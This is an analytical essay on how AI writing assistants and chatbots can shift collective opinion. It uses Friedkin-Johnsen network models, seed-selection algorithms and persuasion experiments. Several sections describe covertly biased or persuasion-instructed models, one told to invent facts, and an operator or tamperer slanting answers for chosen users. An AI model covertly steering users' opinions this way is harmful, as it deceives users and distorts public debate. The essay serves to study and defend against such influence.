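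Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the sign of a person's own gap determines which way that person moves, but this isn't always true, because the inverse mixes in other people's gaps. Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5. Anna hears only Ben, and Ben hears only a group of people who have innate opinions of 1 and listen only to one another. Anna and Ben have innate opinions of 0, so without editing Ben settles at 0.5 and Anna at 0.25. By the paper's rule, an edit with m = 0.95 and ν = 0.6 should raise Anna's opinion, since she hears 0.5, which is below ν. Her opinion instead falls to about 0.243, because the edit lowers what Ben hears by more than it raises what Ben appears to say. The rule holds when all the gaps have the same sign.

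The third proposition compares the final shift in the average with what the paper calls the one-off bias. This is the average change if the AI edits everyone's innate opinion once and nobody influences anybody, which equals (1 - m)(ν - average s). If everyone is equally stubborn, and influence given and received balance, then

shift in average = (1 - λ)/(λ + (1 - λ)(1 - m)) × one-off bias

Multiplying this out gives q(ν - average s), the same shift as for a fixed voice. In the reference population the one-off bias is 0.010 and the shift is 0.021, so the network roughly doubles the bias. The fixed voice's pull was three times its share of a single update, but that share already allowed for the listener's stubbornness, and the one-off bias does not.

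The table gives the multiplier for several values of stubbornness and m.

| Stubbornness λ | m = 0.95 | m = 0.80 | m = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Stronger edits cause a larger total shift but have a smaller multiplier. The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 - λ) is greater than λ. If it is less, people's stubbornness removes more of the bias than repetition adds, and the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. At a stubbornness of 0.3, amplification requires m above about 0.43. At 0.5 or more, the network cannot amplify the bias, however gentle the edit.

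### Simulations on real networks

In the simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the linear edit with a smooth curve f, which they fitted for each topic to the scores of posts before and after Gemma 3 12B edited them. They ran the model on parts of three real networks: Twitter (81,306 users), Facebook (4,039) and Google Plus (107,614).

At the start of each run, they randomly chose a fraction of users to be adopters. The AI edits everything adopters express and nothing other users express. In the main setting, 60 per cent of users are adopters and average stubbornness is 0.3. Innate opinions cluster around 0.75 for 40 per cent of users and around 0.25 for the rest, so the population starts out leaning against. Each run lasts 100 rounds, and they repeated each setting 20 times.

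On abortion, the average opinion on the Twitter network stays on the "against" side without AI and becomes more favourable as the share of adopters grows. Across topics, the stronger the editing bias, the larger the shift in average opinion in the direction of that bias. The shift is largest when people are not very stubborn and when innate opinions are almost evenly split, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side.

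The headline figure, a shift on abortion 8.9 times the one-off bias, is the largest over a range of settings. It probably depends on very low stubbornness, the shape of the fitted curve, or both. With a linear edit, balanced influence and 60 per cent adoption, the ratio could not exceed 1.4 at a stubbornness of 0.3, and could reach 8.9 only if stubbornness was below about 0.06. A curved edit can also make the ratio large by raising some opinions and lowering others, so that the one-off bias (the denominator) nearly cancels in the average while the final shift does not.

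The ratio also depends on how the one-off bias is defined. The bias averages the edit over all users' innate opinions, including those of the 40 per cent who don't use the tool. If it were averaged over adopters alone, the same shift would be about 15 times the average edit. Neither ratio gives the size of the shift itself, which is what matters for public opinion.

### How well the result holds up

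The 0.3 for stubbornness is an assumption. The simulations try other values, but they can't show which one is realistic.

The model also applies the bias in every round, to everything an adopter expresses. Data from the detection company Pangram suggest that 60 per cent is too high for most of what people read on X. Between April and June 2026, Pangram classed 9 per cent of X posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 29 per cent of longer ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. Most ordinary posts on X are under 50 words. However, these figures leave out posts that AI only edited, which are the kind the model describes. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that AI wrote a quarter of the articles people saw on X and helped with another 23 per cent. Those data come from people who chose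 to install an AI detector, and Pangram's chief executive expects other people to see more AI text than these users do.

With the linear edit and the reference population's stubbornness, reducing the edited share from 60 to 9 per cent reduces the pull from 0.065 to 0.010. Editing the same text repeatedly would increase the pull. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* and warned that small biases can accumulate over many steps. Five successive edits with m = 0.95 would move a post 23 per cent of the way to the neutral point. The Friedkin-Johnsen model does not include such chains, because people start each new post from their own opinion.

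Users could also reject the edits, but most probably won't. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political questions and then correct an AI version until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version only 23 per cent of the time, usually slightly. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases and their own paragraph in 16 per cent. In a follow-up, warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on either choice. If people in the reference population published the AI-edited version 63 per cent of the time, the shift in the average would fall from 0.021 to 0.014. People may take more care over posts under their own names than over paragraphs in a paid study.

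In August, LinkedIn removed its AI post enhancement tool, the paper's leading example, and replaced it with a proofreader that shows each suggested change for the user to accept or refuse, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*. People can still paste a draft into any chatbot to have it rewritten.

Readers are unlikely to correct for the edits either. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people posts with and without AI alterations. Participants told the two apart with 49 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. This supports the assumption that readers take the edited opinion for the writer's own. Experiments with autocomplete suggest that the writer may also come to share the edited opinion, an effect the model leaves out.

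I think the linear form of the edit is a bigger problem. With m below 1, editing always brings opinions closer together, but Röttger and colleagues found that readers judged the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller experiment, where 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side, and the heavy users let the model generate much of the text. The effect may therefore depend on how firm a view the writer gives the model.

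The paper's simulations also conflict with the linear form. On Twitter and Google Plus, some people's opinions never settled when stubbornness was low, although the average opinion did. This can happen only if the fitted curve has a slope greater than 1 somewhere, which means the edit moves some opinions further apart.

The difference matters most for polarisation. In the earlier example of two camps, an edit with m = 0.95 narrows the gap between them from 0.409 to 0.385, just as a fixed voice does. An edit that exaggerates, with m = 1.05 and a neutral point of 0.5, widens the gap to 0.437. It also lowers the average from 0.400 to 0.387, because the average was already below the neutral point.

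### Who uses the tool

AI edits would reach fewer political discussions than random adoption implies, because the people who use AI most post less about politics. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing. Among the fifth of users who used AI most, 1.6 per cent of posts were about politics, compared with 5.9 per cent among the fifth who used it least. The heavy users posted more often, but still published well under half as many political posts per person. A given user's posts got more comments and reactions when they showed more AI writing, but the increase was about 1.5 per cent for each 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to make up the difference.

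An appendix to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* simulates the variant in which AI adoption and stubbornness change with opinions. A person's chance of using AI in a given round is 0.6 - σ_φ|x_i - 0.5|, or zero if that is negative. Their stubbornness starts from a maximum that averages 0.3 and falls by σ_λ times the distance between their innate opinion and what they hear. The two σ's set how steeply adoption and stubbornness fall with these distances.

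The average opinion ends further in the direction of the AI's bias when σ_φ is higher, even though a higher σ_φ makes people less likely to use AI at every opinion except 0.5. The same happens when σ_λ is lower, which keeps people more stubborn, although stubbornness reduces the AI's effect in the main simulations. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't explain either result. One possible reason for the second is that the appendix reports the final average itself, not its difference from a run without AI. Less stubborn people may be following the majority, which leans against in these runs.

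Random adoption also obscures differences in audience size. An edit to a post enters the average of every person who reads it, so the same share of adopters can have very different effects depending on how many people read their posts.

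## Choosing whom to influence: opinion maximisation

Much of the research on steering opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model concerns someone with a small budget, such as a health ministry or an advertiser, who can win over a few people and hopes that they will influence the rest. Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013) formalised this problem in *Opinion maximization in social networks*. A campaign picks k people, known as seeds, and fixes their expressed opinions at 1, while everyone else keeps updating. The aim is to pick the k seeds that raise the average equilibrium opinion most. The term "opinion maximisation" now also covers versions where the campaign changes something else, such as people's innate opinions.

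A seed is a fully stubborn agent with an opinion of 1. The campaign therefore changes both the person's opinion and their willingness to revise it.

### A star of five people

Suppose one person, the hub, exchanges views with four others, who hear only the hub. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5, and the hub listens to the four equally. At equilibrium, the hub's opinion is two thirds its own innate opinion plus one third the others' average innate opinion. The proportions are reversed for the others' average opinion. In the average opinion of all five people, the hub's innate opinion has a weight of 0.40 and each of the others' has a weight of 0.15.

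The table shows where the average opinion settles after a campaign changes one person, if everyone starts with an innate opinion of 0.4.

| Change | Made to the hub | Made to one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the expressed opinion at 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Raise the innate opinion to 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Make the person fully stubborn | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last row shows no effect only because everybody already agrees, so it doesn't matter who gives way to whom.

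The random walk that traces opinions to their origins explains the first row. Once person j is a seed, any walk that reaches j stops there and records a 1, where before it would have gone on to record x_j on average. The average opinion therefore rises by (1 - x_j) times the chance that a walk from a randomly chosen person reaches j. For the hub, that chance is 0.6, because a walk that starts at the hub has already reached it and a walk from anyone else reaches it half the time. Since 1 - x_j is also 0.6 for the hub, the average rises by 0.36. A good seed is someone whom many walks reach and who doesn't yet agree with the campaign.

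The hub's innate opinion counts for more only because everyone is equally stubborn. Gionis and colleagues instead give each person's innate opinion a weight of 1 and add a weight for each contact. If each contact also has a weight of 1, the hub's stubbornness is 0.2 and the others' is 0.5, and each of the five innate opinions has a weight of 0.20 in the average equilibrium opinion. Gionis and colleagues prove that innate opinions count equally in every network where any two people give each other the same weight. The average equilibrium opinion then equals the average innate opinion, so a campaign that changes innate opinions should pick the people with the lowest ones. The network still matters when choosing seeds. With the same weights, fixing the hub's expressed opinion takes the average to 0.76, compared with 0.61 for one of the others.

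### Why the best seeds are hard to find

A campaign that wants ten seeds in a network of 1,000 people has about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to choose from. Gionis and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method that solves this problem exactly on every network. Such a method would also solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

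Their proof uses one of those problems, vertex cover, which is to decide whether k people can be chosen so that every link in a network has at least one of them at an end. Suppose that all innate opinions are 0 and that everyone has d contacts, each with the same weight as the person's own innate opinion. If the seeds cover every link, everyone else has only seeds as contacts and settles at d/(d + 1). If the seeds miss a link, the two people at its ends each have a contact who is not a seed, so both settle lower. The average therefore reaches its highest conceivable value, with every non-seed at d/(d + 1), only if the network has a cover of size k. A method that always found the best seeds would therefore also determine whether such a cover exists.

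This gives a population little protection, because a campaign doesn't need the very best set, and good sets are much easier to find.

### Greedy selection

The simplest approach is the greedy algorithm, which chooses seeds one at a time. It tries every person as the first seed and keeps the one that raises the average opinion most, then tries everyone else as the second seed, and so on until it has k seeds.

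This works well because each seed makes the others less useful. In the star, making one of the four other people a seed raises the average by 0.166 if there are no seeds yet, but by only 0.06 if the hub is already a seed. Walks that would have reached the new seed now stop at the hub. A function is submodular if adding a person to a set never raises the function's value by more than adding the same person to a subset would. Gionis and colleagues prove that the average opinion is submodular and that an extra seed never lowers it.

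Submodularity guarantees that the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the greatest possible increase. Suppose the seeds chosen so far fall short of the best set of k seeds by some gap. Adding all k members of the best set would close the gap, and submodularity implies that their separate gains add up to at least as much. One of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 - 1/k)^k of the original one, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37. The algorithm often does better than the guarantee. With two seeds in the star, it picks the hub and one other person and reaches 0.82, the best possible result.

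The greedy algorithm is slow because it has to compute a new equilibrium for every candidate at every step. In the experiments of Gionis and colleagues, each equilibrium took 50 to 100 rounds of averaging. Choosing ten seeds from their largest network, which has 635,585 people, would require computing more than six million equilibria. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* reports that a single greedy step can take days on networks of hundreds of thousands of people.

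Gionis and colleagues therefore also tried quick rules for choosing people. On small networks, including a karate club with 34 members and a group of 62 dolphins, the greedy algorithm did best, but picking whoever had the most contacts came close. They then simulated a campaign to promote data mining among computer scientists, using two networks of co-authors. They took a list of data-mining keywords and set each author's innate opinion to the share of them that appeared in the author's tags or paper titles. On the smaller network, with 45,329 authors, the best rule favoured people who had many contacts and low innate opinions. On the larger one, picking the people with the most contacts did just as well, because they already tended to have low innate opinions. Picking people only for their low innate opinions did badly on both networks.

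### Changing innate opinions, stubbornness or links

The problem is much easier if the campaign changes innate opinions and leaves people free to respond to others. The average opinion is a weighted sum of innate opinions, so raising person i's innate opinion to 1 adds (1 - s_i) times that person's weight, whoever else the campaign has chosen. The best k people are therefore those with the k largest gains, and the only difficulty is computing the weights in a large network.

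*Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (2023) gives an approximate method for networks where influence can run in one direction only, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, find the exact answer. Their algorithm first estimates everyone's potential contribution to within a known error, then refines the estimates only for people whose place in the top k is still uncertain. They tested it on eight networks, the largest with 58.7 million people. Finding the best 64 people in that network took under three minutes when stubbornness was spread evenly between 0.01 and 1. It took almost half an hour when most people had low stubbornness, because opinions then travel further before they die out.

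*Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further by examining only part of the network. It studies a campaign that lowers opinion by setting k innate opinions to 0, which is the same problem in reverse. The method follows random walks from a sample of 10,000 people. On a network of 7.5 million people, it was about 37 times as fast as an earlier sampling method and chose people about equally well. The largest test network had 41.7 million people.

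The method is fast, but its accuracy guarantee is weak. With high probability, choosing k people gives an average within kε of the best possible, and the sample size must grow in proportion to 1/ε². A sample of 10,000 corresponds to an ε on the order of 0.01, so the permitted error for 50 people is about 0.5. But in this version of the model, nobody's innate opinion has a weight above 1/n, so 50 people out of 41.7 million can't move the average by more than about 0.000001. Any 50 people would therefore satisfy the guarantee, and the support for the method comes from its tests.

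Choosing targets is harder when the campaign changes people's stubbornness instead of their opinions. In *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) keep every innate opinion fixed and let the campaign make k people more or less open to influence. They prove that some optimal solution makes each target either as stubborn or as open as the rules allow. Choosing the best k people is NP-hard, and the greedy algorithm has no approximation guarantee here.

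In one example from Abebe and colleagues, three people all listen to one another. Person 1 has an innate opinion of 1, the other two have 0, and everyone's stubbornness is 0.1. Reducing person 3's stubbornness to 0.001 on its own raises the sum of opinions by 0.493. (The paper gives 1.493, which is the new sum, not the increase.) If person 1 has already become fully stubborn, the gain is only 0.168, but it rises to 0.191 if person 2 has also become more open. Gains can therefore shrink or grow as the campaign adds targets, so greedy selection, which picks the best next target at each step, can miss people who are valuable only in combination. Abebe and colleagues nevertheless found that it beat two simple rules in tests, including one on a Twitter network of 548 people with opinions estimated from posts about an election in Delhi.

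The right target also depends on whether the campaign can change people's stubbornness or their innate opinions. Take a five-person star in which the hub has an innate opinion of 1 but a stubbornness of only 0.001, and the others have innate opinions of 0 and a stubbornness of 0.1. The hub agrees with the campaign but is easily swayed, and the average opinion settles at 0.01. Making the hub fully stubborn raises the average to 0.92, whereas changing the innate opinion of one of the others to 1 raises it to only 0.26. If the hub is instead fully stubborn with an innate opinion of 0, no change in stubbornness helps, because everyone's innate opinion is 0. Changing the hub's innate opinion to 1 then raises the average to 0.92.

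A campaign could also add links, for example through a platform's suggestions of whom to follow. New two-way links can't change the average opinion under the weights that Gionis and colleagues use, but they can when everyone is equally stubborn. For example, if the hub of the original star has an innate opinion of 0 and the others have 0.5, the average settles at 0.30. Linking everyone to everyone raises the average to 0.40, because the hub loses its special position. Links affect disagreement more directly. Sun and colleagues choose 50 new links from 10,000 candidates to reduce polarisation and disagreement together, and the most useful links join people who are close in the network but express very different opinions.

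All these versions concern the average opinion at equilibrium, but opinions may not have settled by the date of an election. *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (2022) shows that choosing the best seeds remains NP-hard when the aim is to maximise the total opinion at a fixed time or the number of votes in a plurality election. It also considers a rule that compares candidates in pairs, for which the objective isn't submodular.

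The median matters more than the average in a two-party vote because it shows which side has the majority. In *Countering Election Sway*, Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025) let a planner turn k people into "stooges", who keep their innate opinions but become fully stubborn. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best possible median. One difficulty is that a stooge at exactly 0.5 can raise neighbours' opinions well above 0 without changing any votes, so greedy selection may use its k choices to raise opinions that never pass 0.5. On real networks, their methods still often found a small fraction of people who could swing the result.

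### Planners who don't know everything

These algorithms usually assume that the planner knows the whole network and each person's innate opinion and stubbornness. No real campaign has this information, and researchers have begun to ask how much of it matters.

*Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) considers an attacker who knows who is connected to whom but not what anyone thinks. The attacker changes k innate opinions to 1 to increase disagreement or polarisation, not to raise the average. If opinions start close together, a method that uses only the network achieves at least a constant fraction of what an attacker with full information could. That fraction may be small. The guarantee is at most a sixteenth if the average innate opinion is 0.4 and the theorem's three technical parameters are each one fifth, which the paper treats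 as a reasonable upper limit. The experiments are more worrying, because the attacker who knew only the network increased disagreement about as much as existing methods that also used the opinions.

The most recent work takes the opposite case, where the planner knows the network but has unreliable estimates of innate opinions. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis, Terzi and colleagues (2026) look for the stubbornness values that give the highest average opinion under worst-case errors in those estimates. With perfect information, the planner would make the person with the highest innate opinion fully stubborn and everyone else completely open, so the whole population would end up agreeing with that person. This plan fails if the estimate of that person's opinion is wrong.

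Under one of the two models of error, the best plan either relies on a single person whose opinion is known reliably or spreads influence over several people with high estimated opinions. In the second case, each person's weight is inversely proportional to their estimated opinion, so they all contribute equally to the average and no single error does more damage than another. Suppose the top three estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and any one of the true opinions might be 0. Relying on the first person gives an average of 0.9 if the estimate is right and 0 if it is wrong. Spreading influence over all three, with weights of about 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, gives 0.74 if every estimate is right and 0.50 in the worst case.

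Theologis and colleagues also prove that, if everyone can influence everyone else through some chain of people, the planner can produce any distribution of influence by setting stubbornness alone. This makes an exact solution possible, unlike in the version where only k people can change. They tested the method on four networks with 32,223 to 1.3 million nodes. A version that limits how much influence the planner can redistribute took about seven to eight minutes on a laptop for the largest network.

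However, this model gives the planner unrealistic power. The unlimited solution sets most people's stubbornness to zero, and the limited one can still adjust the stubbornness of very many people. Theologis and colleagues drew the opinions and stubbornness values at random, as Wang and colleagues did for their main tests. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can handle large networks, but not that anyone could change these people's minds.

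### Why an assistant has no seeds to choose

Seed selection is difficult because the campaign can reach only k people. An assistant that everyone uses doesn't have this limit. Abebe and colleagues point out that most versions of the problem become trivial without the limit, because the solution is to make the same change to nearly everybody.

An assistant also differs from a seed in how it influences people. A seed stops every random walk that reaches it, while an assistant gives the walk a small chance of stopping at each person. If stubbornness and reliance are uniform, the assistant's pull is therefore the same in any network. In the star, an assistant with a reliance of 0.05 has a pull of 0.048 on the hub and on each of the others. The operator would gain nothing from a map of the network, which is the main input the selection algorithms need.

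The assistant has little influence in such a small group. When everyone gives it some attention, its weight is 0.048, compared with 0.37 for the hub's innate opinion and 0.14 for each of the others'. But the assistant's weight stays the same as the population grows, while the remaining weight is divided among more innate opinions. With these values of stubbornness and reliance, the assistant outweighs the average person in any group of more than 20.

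In the reference population, the assistant's pull is 0.104. If that population has a million people, the average person's innate opinion has a weight of about 0.0000009, so the assistant has about as much weight as 117,000 average people. A campaign that picked ten or even a thousand typical people would have very little influence compared with the assistant. A few people with exceptional audiences could matter, since the hub of an equally stubborn star network keeps a weight of about a third however many others there are.

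Results about small groups of influential people show that a campaign with a limited budget can sometimes achieve a lot by choosing its targets well. It doesn't follow that an assistant's influence depends on reaching such people, or that protecting them would remove most of that influence. Under uniform reliance, the operator mainly chooses which position the answers support.

### Where the choice of people matters again

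Real reliance is uneven, so it matters who uses an assistant. Suppose only one person in the star uses it, again with a reliance of 0.05. The assistant's average pull on the group is 0.020 if that person is the hub and 0.007 otherwise. An operator who could recruit only a limited number of users would face almost the original problem. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* studies this case, in which a stubborn agent chooses k people to address. It shows that greedy selection again achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible increase in total opinion.

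If the star had a million people around the hub and only the hub used the assistant, the average pull would be 0.016, about a third of what it would be if everyone used it. No real population depends this much on one person, but a count of users can still be misleading. An assistant that helps a few widely read journalists or politicians form their views may influence many people who never use it.

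The choice of whom to influence also matters again if the assistant treats users differently. Suppose the operator, or someone who has tampered with the assistant's instructions, can change the position it supports for k chosen users. If stubbornness and reliance are uniform, changing the position one user hears has the same effect as changing that user's innate opinion by β(1 - λ)/λ times as much. This factor is 0.05 in the star and about 0.12 in the reference population. The best targets are therefore the people who have the greatest weight in the average and whose answers still have the most room to change. The gains from different users add up, so an operator who knew the weights could rank users instead of running a greedy search.

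An operator who only wanted to move the average opinion would do better to change the answers for everyone. Targeting makes sense if each altered answer costs money or risks discovery, or if the aim is to win a close vote. Targeting also requires information that conversations alone may not provide, such as who listens to a user and how much. A company that runs both an assistant and a social network can get this information more easily.

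People who want to counter an assistant's influence usually do have a limited budget. A public health agency or a group of fact-checkers can't talk privately to everybody, so it has to decide whom to inform. Choosing typical people would achieve little, because defenders would have to lower the innate opinions of about 58,000 people in every million from 0.4 to 0 to bring the average in the reference population back from 0.421 to 0.400. They therefore need people with large audiences. Ristache and colleagues suggest that finding the pivotal people in a network can help to protect it, though an attacker can target the same people. If defenders are unsure what these people think, the result of Theologis and colleagues is a reason to spread their effort over several of them, even if one looks like the best choice.

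## How far a conversation with an assistant moves opinion

Persuasion experiments are the best evidence for a value to replace the reliance of 0.05 that we assumed for the reference population. Most compare the opinions of people who talked to an assistant or read its text with those of people who did neither. To turn the difference into a value of β, we also need to know which position the assistant supported and what the comparison group did instead.

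### Assistants told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in the UK with a total of 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The models were told to argue for one side. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people ended 9.4 points closer to the assistant's side on average. Those who initially disagreed with that side moved 15.2 points.

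The size of the effect depended on how the assistant argued. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 moved people by 8.6 points and a version from March 2025 by 11.8. The two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from general text. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

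When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62 per cent of the March 2025 model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But falsehood doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent its facts, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The conversations that combined the most effective settings moved people by 15.9 points.

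In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. This implies that reading the message moved people by about 7 points and talking by about 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are much larger, so their estimate is probably better, but even on their figures about two thirds of the effect comes from arguments that could be printed in a leaflet.

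Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) tested chatbots during election campaigns in three countries. In the US experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (*Artificial intelligence*, the journal's press release on Nature Asia, 2025). After three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate was 2 to 3 points higher on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai's commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

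The effects elsewhere were larger. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and Brewminate reports an average shift of ten points in those countries. In Massachusetts, the shift on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs was also in double digits.

These results fit the averaging rule's prediction that people further from a source move further towards it. The US chatbots had more effect on the other candidate's supporters than on their own candidate's. In the British experiments, the people who disagreed moved about 1.6 times as far as the average participant. The rule predicts this if they also started about 1.6 times as far from the assistant's side, for instance at 19 points when the average was 50. Distance is less likely to explain the differences between elections. Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump more firmly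 than Massachusetts voters had about psychedelics, which the model represents as a higher λ.

### Influence that nobody asked for

The assistants that a billion people use are more likely to influence opinion through a slant that users haven't requested and may not notice than by trying to win an argument, which they aren't normally instructed to do.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which. The topics were obscure, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift than Democrats who used the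 neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model multiplied those odds by about four in both parties.

Odds can't be converted into points on the 0 to 1 scale without the underlying answers. A second task gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Participants divided a city's spare budget among four services, discussed the division with their model and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative model moved about 8 per cent of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model moved about as much the other way. These figures are changes from people's first answers, not differences from the neutral group. Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

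The neutral model was also an imperfect baseline. On the liberal-supported topics, it made both Democrats and Republicans more liberal, and the liberal model moved them no further. An experiment that compares a slanted assistant with a neutral one therefore misses any influence they share.

A slanted assistant can also shift users' opinions through their own writing. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) studied autocomplete, which offers to finish a writer's sentence. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended nearly half a point closer to that view, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote without help. A static list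 of the same arguments had less effect.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded participants' opinions weeks before, so participants were less likely to remember their earlier answers and adjust the new ones to please the researchers. The opinions of people who received suggestions again moved towards those suggestions, while the control group's did not. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

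In the first experiment, the shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because these people selected themselves and may already have differed from the control group. If the finding holds, measuring influence by how much AI text people accept would underestimate it.

Fisher's and Williams-Ceci's teams both deliberately biased their models. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested a model with no political instructions. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o. All then answered questions on related issues, such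 as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's default summary averaged 3.57, although the summary was factually accurate. Readers of summaries with a deliberately liberal framing averaged 3.67, and readers of those with a conservative framing averaged 3.36. The 0.10 difference between Wikipedia and the default summary is small and barely statistically significant. It was not significant for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and it is based on two historical events. Still, of these results, it is the closest to what an ordinary assistant does.

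### What people ask in practice

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined people who wanted information. Its survey suggests that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used an assistant to learn about matters relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In its experiments, with 2,858 people, talking to an assistant improved the accuracy of political beliefs about as much as searching the internet did. The experiments measured knowledge rather than support for a policy, so they can't be used to estimate β, but they show that an assistant can replace another source without making people less well informed.

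Most political use of AI is practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5 per cent of users' messages in political conversations. Few of these exchanges resemble a debate in which the chatbot tries to persuade the user.

Participants' opinions shifted in Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, even though about 81 per cent began by asking what the topic was and only about 6 per cent asked for the model's own view. Someone who asks a factual question has no particular reason to expect a political answer, and the slant may lie in which facts the model presents first.

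### From an effect to a value of β

Suppose a user's innate opinion is 0.40, the people around them are also at 0.40, and an assistant argues for 1.00. One update that includes the assistant moves the user by (1 - λ)β times the gap of 0.60. If an experiment finds that the user moves by 0.10, the conversation has closed a sixth of the gap, so

(1 - λ)β = 0.10/0.60 = 0.167

With λ = 0.3, β is 0.167/0.7, or about 0.24. If everyone in the reference population were exposed like this in every round, the assistant's pull would be

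q = 0.167/(0.3 + 0.167) = 0.36

and the average opinion would rise from 0.40 to about 0.61. The final shift is more than twice the shift in the experiment.

The table applies the same calculation to several of the results. It assumes that participants started at 0.40 and the assistant's position was 1.00, so it compares effect sizes and doesn't reconstruct each experiment. One point on a 0 to 100 scale equals 0.01, and one point on a 1 to 5 scale equals 0.25.

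| Result | Immediate effect | Share of gap closed | β at λ = 0.3 | q if exposure is constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the US presidential race | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| British policy issues, average | 0.094 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Chatbots in Canada and Poland | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Biased autocomplete | about 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| British policy issues, most persuasive settings | 0.159 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

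The reference population's reliance of 0.05 is therefore close to the weakest result in the table. On this reading, reliance depends on the model as well as the user's habits. The two versions of GPT-4o would have values of about 0.21 and 0.28, so a company could raise β by a third with an update, without anyone using the assistant more often.

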